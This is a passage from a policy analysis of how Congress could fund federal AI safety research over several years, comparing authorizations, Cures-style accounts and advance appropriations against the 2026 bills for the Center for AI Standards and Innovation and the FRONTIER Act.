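Congress could not easily have put NSF's targets into an account like NIH's, because offsets on that scale would have been hard to find. Members might have reduced the promised amount before creating the account, as they did with NIH's money between 2015 and 2016. Even so, a smaller promise might have served NSF better. An account of $4.8 billion would have covered only 13 percent of the growth in the 2022 targets, but that is more than three times what NSF received above its old budget in the first four years.

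## Applying these devices to AI safety research

A multi-year funding commitment to AI safety research would start from a much smaller budget than NIH's or NSF's. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's main office for testing advanced AI systems, had up to $10 million in FY2026, about 2 percent of the average annual Cures Act installment for NIH.

AI safety research here means testing, understanding and controlling AI systems. It includes checking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, working out how a model reaches its answers, and finding ways to keep automated systems under human control. Most AI research has other aims, such as making models more capable or using them in medicine, and most federal AI money goes to that work.

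### General AI money and safety money

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 gave NSF five years of authorizations for AI research and education. The last two were $1,005 million for FY2024 and $1,055 million for FY2025, according to NSF, which lists no authorized sum for FY2026. (NSF's table prints the amounts beside a pilot scheme for fast-moving topics, but the Act authorized them for its whole NSF programme.)

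By Congressional Research Service figures, NSF planned to spend about $636 million on AI in FY2024, or 63 percent of the authorized sum. The comparison is rough, because NSF's tally of AI work may not cover the same activities as the Act. AI has since fared better than the rest of the agency. The Trump administration's FY2026 request would have cut NSF by 57 percent but included $655 million for AI, slightly more than in FY2024. AI's share of NSF's budget would have risen from 7 percent to 17 percent.

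These totals cover all kinds of AI research. In 2023, NSF announced $10.9 million in grants through Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, its clearest safety programme, with support from the philanthropies Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The grants equalled less than 2 percent of NSF's planned AI spending for the following year. Other NSF grants fund work on reliability or on how models reach their answers, but they are spread across directorates, so Congress has no single safety budget to protect.

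The largest figure in the debate is even less specific. In May 2024 four senators from both parties, led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, published a roadmap calling for at least $32 billion a year of nondefence spending on AI innovation, a figure they took from a national commission on AI. That was about three and a half times NSF's whole budget, and safety testing was one of many items it was meant to cover. The roadmap had no legal force, and Congress funded the next fiscal year with a stopgap.

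The Center is the closest thing to a separate federal budget for AI safety. The Commerce Department set it up inside NIST in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for FY2024 and, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the same for FY2026. Both amounts are ceilings, so NIST could spend less without defying Congress.

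The House Science Committee reported that the President requested $27 million for the Center for FY2027. The request would cut NIST as a whole by 54 percent, although two-thirds of that cut comes from ending one-time projects that members of Congress had added. About $11 million of the Center's increase would expand its testing of American and foreign systems for capabilities, vulnerabilities and national security threats. Another $5 million would go to publishing evaluations and "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values", so even the Center's budget would not go entirely to safety.

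The table separates the two kinds of funding, in millions of dollars.

| Sum | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Senate roadmap, per year | All nondefence AI innovation | 32,000 |
| NSF authorization, FY2024 | All NSF work on AI | 1,005 |
| NSF plan, FY2024 | All NSF work on AI | 636 |
| NIST's AI programme, FY2026 | AI measurement and standards, including the Center | 56 |
| Center, FY2026 | Mostly safety and security testing | up to 10 |
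| Center, FY2027 request | The same, plus work on "American values" | 27 |

Under the current stopgap, the Center's requested increase has to wait for a full-year bill.

### Funding clauses in the 2026 bills

Members of Congress proposed three sums for federal AI oversight within seven weeks in the summer of 2026, each smaller than the last.

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that it would "appropriate" $100 million a year for the Center from 2027 to 2029. But the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* described the sum as an authorization. The difference matters because only an appropriation would have given the Center the $300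 million. The law firm's reading is probably right, since a later analysis on the forum LessWrong also calls the sum an authorization.

Three weeks later the House Science Committee unanimously approved Obernolte's narrower bill, H.R. 9363, which would write the Center into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) authorizes $20 million a year for FY2027 through FY2032. It appropriates no money and contains no fee or offset.

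That $20 million is less than the $27 million the President requested for FY2027. Because the House treats an authorized sum as a ceiling, a member could object to an appropriation that matched the request. The House can set such an objection aside, but a bill meant to strengthen the Center should not give grounds for one. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, said he supported a higher figure and would work with the sponsors on it.

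The bill's dates are also slightly inconsistent. It authorizes money through FY2032, but the section that sets up the Center expires five years after enactment. If the bill became law in January 2027, the Center's legal basis would end in January 2032, more than eight months before the end of the last authorized fiscal year.

The bill also requires that the House and Senate committees overseeing NIST receive a yearly report on the Center's budget and goals. NIH's reports under the Cures Act also went to the appropriations committees, and adding those committees to H.R. 9363 would require no extra money.

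On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which reworks part of their June draft. It would require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to outside audits. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and license the outside assessors. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, covers all nine sections and describes no authorization, appropriation or offset.

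The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to register each year and pay a fee that covers the cost of running the register. The fee would not cover writing rules, reviewing incident reports or licensing assessors, which would take most of the office's effort. The fee clause also does not let the office keep the money. Federal receipts go to the Treasury by default, and an agency needs permission from Congress to spend them.

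The rulemaking deadlines would also start running before the office had any money of its own. The Under Secretary would have to issue three sets of rules within 180 days of enactment, but developers would not have to register or pay until at least a year after enactment. If the President signed the bill on 1 January 2027, the rules would be due by 30 June 2027 and the first fees would arrive in 2028. The current stopgap's ban on new activities would also apply to the office, and the next stopgap could well repeat it. Commerce could perhaps borrow staff who already do similar work.

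*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the LessWrong analysis, notes that the bill creates this office in one line of its definitions. The new version dropped the June draft's $100 million a year, its special hiring powers and its broader power to charge fees, and it never mentions the Center. The post predicts "an unprepared, underpowered office". Its objection to losing the hiring powers is stronger than its objection to losing the $100 million, because appropriators can fund an office without an authorization. Special pay could help from the first day in a field where companies outbid the government for staff.

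| Proposal | Office | Promised sum | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Center | $100 million a year authorized, FY2027–29 | Broader than in the FRONTIER Act |
| H.R. 9363, June | Center | $20 million a year authorized, FY2027–32 | None |
| FRONTIER Act, July | New Under Secretary | None | Covers registration only |

Two other proposals would put a regulator in the Commerce Department. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Both would need many skilled examiners, whose salaries would depend on the same yearly vote as the Center's unless the bill appropriates money or lets the regulator spend the fees it collects.

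The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that a proposed rule for testing models before release would bind only to the extent that the Center had the staff and tools to keep up with each new model. A regulator without enough examiners would have to delay releases or approve models it had barely tested, and either would weaken support for the law.

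*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. No floor vote on them appeared close in the autumn.

### Proposals for steadier funding, and the objections

#### Putting the Center into law

Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick formed the Center by renaming an institute that the Biden administration had set up, though the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* credits him with creating it. The Center exists at the Secretary's discretion, so a later Secretary could close it without asking Congress. H.R. 9363 would remove that power for five years.

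A law like this protects an office's existence more than its budget. If the Center received only $1 million a year, it would still exist and have the same legal duties. Those duties might still help it get funding, because supporters could point to work that Congress had ordered but not paid for.

The Center's duties are also broad. Besides testing models for weapons risks and studying how models work, it would compare American and foreign systems and help keep the United States ahead in AI. A director could spend nearly the whole budget on those comparisons and still obey the law. Congress could reserve a share for safety research, as it reserved $2 billion of the chip subsidies for older types of chip.

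#### A larger authorization

When the House Science Committee considered H.R. 9363, Obernolte proposed raising the authorization to $100 million a year. He called $20 million "insufficient" for the Center's duties but withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the Center needed. Babin wanted to avoid a figure that would "undermine future progress on the bill". Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's limit of 15 specially paid technical experts.

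Uncertainty about the right amount is a good reason not to fix a budget for ten years, but it does much less to justify $20 million, which is also a guess. Congress could authorize $100 million and appropriate less while the Center learned how to use the money. The larger authorization would use no budget room, but it would be a very weak commitment.

#### Emergency money

The 2024 Senate roadmap suggested emergency appropriations to close the gap between existing AI spending and $32 billion, which would have avoided the spending caps then in force. But a President who disagreed could have refused the emergency designation, as President Trump did with NSF's construction money in 2025. It is also hard to present a research programme as an emergency every year for ten years.

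#### A fee on developers

A broader fee than the one in the FRONTIER Act could pay for research as well as administration. Suppose Congress wanted $200 million a year and charged only the bill's top tier of developers, which have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. If five companies qualified, each would owe $40 million a year. For a company at the bottom of that tier, that would be about 1.2 percent of its average yearly AI spending.

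A fee could also make the programme easier to enact, because the expected revenue would offset some or all of the cost. In 2019, Congress renewed funding for patient-centred outcomes research, which has its own fee on health insurers, for ten years. If slow reviews held up their products, developers might even defend a regulator they were paying.

The small number of payers is a weakness, however, because five companies can organise against a fee far more easily than thousands of insurers and employers can, and a merger or a failed company would reduce the budget. Some people would also distrust safety research that depended on the industry's continued growth. A compulsory fee set in law would cause less distrust than a voluntary donation, because no company could threaten to stop paying over an unwelcome result.

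#### Making developers pay for the tests directly

The FRONTIER Act would instead require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and the very largest to also retain a licensed assessor that reports at least every six months. Congress would need to appropriate money only for supervising the assessors. The requirement would stay in force until Congress passed a law to end it, so it would have the main advantage of mandatory spending without using up any budget room.

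In *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment praised this part of the bill as a fast way to build testing capacity outside the executive branch. That capacity would also be harder for a President to cut off, because a President who disliked the programme could neglect the licensing office but could not freeze the money that companies paid to assessors.

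Auditors may not be independent, because the developers they audit pay them. The bill bars auditors and developers from holding a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on an audit's results. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, because there are only about five leading laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. The technology trade group NetChoice objected that the auditing rules in the June draft could expose companies' trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner.

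Paid assessments would also leave some research dependent on grants. An assessor examines one company's models and precautions. It has little reason to spend five years studying how models form goals, or to publish a method that its competitors could use.

#### The objection to any long commitment

AI changes quickly enough that a ten-year research plan could be out of date within two or three years. If Congress had written an AI safety research law in 2020 with a funding ceiling for each project, like those in the Cures Act, it might have set aside a large sum for problems that researchers no longer consider important.

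Congress could fix the total and leave its use open, but a later administration could then redirect the money. This happened with the chip research money, when a new Commerce Secretary cancelled shared laboratories and began buying stakes in companies. AI safety is especially exposed to this risk because administrations disagree about what it means, and the Center has already dropped "safety" from its name. A sensible compromise would be for Congress to name broad kinds of work, such as testing dangerous capabilities and studying how models reach their answers, and give each a minimum share without naming particular projects.

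### An illustration: $2 billion over ten years

Suppose Congress wanted to spend $2 billion on AI safety research over ten years. No bill proposes this, and the example is only meant to compare three ways of writing the same commitment.

#### Choosing the yearly amounts

The table shows two ways to spread the $2 billion. One follows the pattern of the Cures Act's payments to NIH, and the other provides $200 million every year. The last column shows how much the programme would have to carry over at the end of each year under the Cures pattern if it spent everything it received in the first two years and about $206 million a year after that. Amounts are in millions of dollars and rounded.

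| Year | Cures-shaped payments | Level payments | Cures-shaped money held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 147 | 200 | 0 |
| 2 | 207 | 200 | 0 |
| 3 | 296 | 200 | 91 |
| 4 | 205 | 200 | 90 |
| 5 | 168 | 200 | 53 |
| 6 | 207 | 200 | 54 |
| 7 | 452 | 200 | 300 |
| 8 | 170 | 200 | 264 |
| 9 | 53 | 200 | 112 |
| 10 | 94 | 200 | 0 |
| Total | 2,000 | 2,000 | – |

A programme that spent the Cures-shaped payments as they arrived would shrink by 88 percent between years seven and nine. The President's FY2027 request includes $16.1 million for 34 new AI positions at NIST and related work, or about $470,000 per position. Using that figure as a rough guide, the programme could support about 960 people in year seven and 110 in year nine. Level payments would support about 420 people each year, before accounting for inflation.

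If the money had no expiry date, the programme could smooth out the drop by saving some for later years. But it would have to hold $300 million unspent at the end of year seven, and Congress could rescind a balance that large to save money, or the White House could delay spending it. Programme managers would also have to turn down good proposals in a year of record funding. NIH seems to have saved little of its Cures money this way, since it carried only $47 million from earlier years into FY2025.

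Level payments lose buying power as costs rise. If costs rose by 3 percent a year, $200 million in year ten would buy what $153 million bought in year one. Congress could instead start at $174 million and raise the payment by 3 percent each year, reaching $228 million in year ten for the same $2 billion total. Research on large models also needs a great deal of computing, whose price may move differently from wages, so no fixed schedule will match costs exactly.

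#### The same promise in three forms

| | Bare authorization | Cures-style account | Advance appropriation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed at enactment | No budget room | About $2 billion of savings, if Congress follows the Cures Act, and a special scoring rule | Room for the full $2 billion, from savings or added borrowing |
| If a later Congress does nothing | No money | The year's payment stays locked in the account | The year's payment arrives |
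| What the President could hold up | Whatever Congress appropriates that year | Payments that Congress has released | Payments that have become available |

**A bare authorization** would be the easiest to pass. Each year's $200 million would have to come out of the allocation that NIST and NSF share with NASA and the Justice Department. That is about a quarter of 1 percent of the subcommittee's $78.0 billion for FY2026, so appropriators could find it if they wanted to. Meeting NSF's targets would have taken billions. Appropriators might therefore fund a larger share of a small authorization, but the law would not require it. Congress provided 5 percent of the growth it promised NSF in 2022. At that rate, the programme would receive about $100 million over the decade.

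**A Cures-style account** would need savings of about $2 billion, a little under a third of what the Cures Act raised for its three accounts. Congress would still vote on each payment, as with NIH's money, but the payments would not compete with funding for NASA or the Justice Department for room in the allocation.

Under this form, Congress can still miss a payment through neglect, so the law should state that it can release the money later under the same scoring rule, a point the Cures Act left uncertain. The rule should also stay in force for a few years after the last scheduled payment, so that the programme does not lose its final instalment to a deadlock in year ten.

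A designer would also have to avoid basing the payment schedule on when savings become available, as seems to have happened with NIH. If the savings for AI safety arrived unevenly, Congress could look for a steadier source, such as a fee on AI developers, or pay the money out more slowly than it saved it.

An advance appropriation would use the words "there is appropriated" for all ten yearly sums, as the CHIPS Act did for semiconductors over six fiscal years. The money would arrive each year, even in years with shutdowns or stopgap funding bills.

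The whole $2 billion cost would fall on the Congress that passed the funding. That is about 4 percent of the $52.7 billion that Congress provided for semiconductors without any offset. Chip makers could point to factories in particular states, but safety researchers would need another argument. Congress would also have to exempt the money from later allocations, as it did for the chip funds. Otherwise each year's $200 million could count against that year's allocation, which would give appropriators a reason to repeal the rest.

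#### What the President could still withhold

Under all three forms, the President could still try to withhold the money once an agency could spend it. Ordinary yearly appropriations are the most exposed to a pocket rescission. If the programme still had $80 million of one-year money uncommitted in late August, the White House could try to withhold it until it expired.

Money without an expiry date would survive that tactic, and Congress could omit the expiry date from any of the three forms. Delay would then be the greater danger. A freeze at the start of year seven under the smoothed Cures schedule could hold up about $506 million, a quarter of the ten-year total. With level payments, spent each year, it would hold up $200 million. A legal victory two years later might come too late for a laboratory that had lost its staff to an AI company.

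The administration could also release all of the money but redirect it to other work. It could cancel grants for research on how models form goals and spend the remaining money on comparing Chinese and American systems, which would be one of the Center's duties under H.R. 9363. The three forms differ greatly in how well they protect the amount of funding, but only the wording on permitted uses can prevent this kind of redirection.

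### Why a new programme is more exposed than NSF

NSF received almost none of the promised growth but kept roughly its old budget of $8.8 billion. A new AI safety programme would start with no budget, so the same reluctance to spend more that limited NSF's growth would leave the programme with almost nothing.

Placing the programme in the Center would help only a little. The programme would start with $10 million a year, so 95 percent of a $200 million annual budget would still be new money. If Congress then froze the Center's funding, the programme would receive $100 million over ten years.

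Stopgap funding bills widen the gap between NSF and a new programme, because they continue NSF's funding but can shut out a programme that had none the year before. In ordinary negotiations, too, a cut to NSF appears in budget tables as a loss, and universities across the country are ready to complain about it. When Congress declines to start a programme, there are no staff to lay off and no grants to cancel, and the researchers it would have funded may not know they would have received money.

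AI safety has some advantages that a new programme in another field would lack. It costs little, and the Center's bill passed its committee with no votes against. The administration sought to halve NSF's budget but asked to increase the agency's AI funding and nearly triple the Center's. These requests may reflect more interest in competing with China than in safety, but they give safety researchers a budget line to build on.

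AI safety research could get around its missing base by starting within an existing appropriation. NSF receives a lump sum for research and can fund safety work without a new law, as it did in 2023. These grants could continue under a stopgap, and researchers in the field would come to depend on them. But NSF could end them just as easily, because Congress would not have specifically directed it to fund them.

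Congress could instead appropriate the first two years of funding, $400 million in the level version, in the law that creates the programme. That would pay for staff, computing and a first round of grants without waiting for the next spending bill. But it would not automatically create a base, because a stopgap usually continues what the last regular appropriations acts provided, and money from a separate law may not count. NSF's supplemental money for FY2023 was gone from its budget the next year, and the All of Us study got almost no ordinary funding to replace its Cures money. Supporters of an AI safety programme would therefore need to win some ordinary funding while the special money was still arriving, when appropriators would have the least reason to think the programme needed it.
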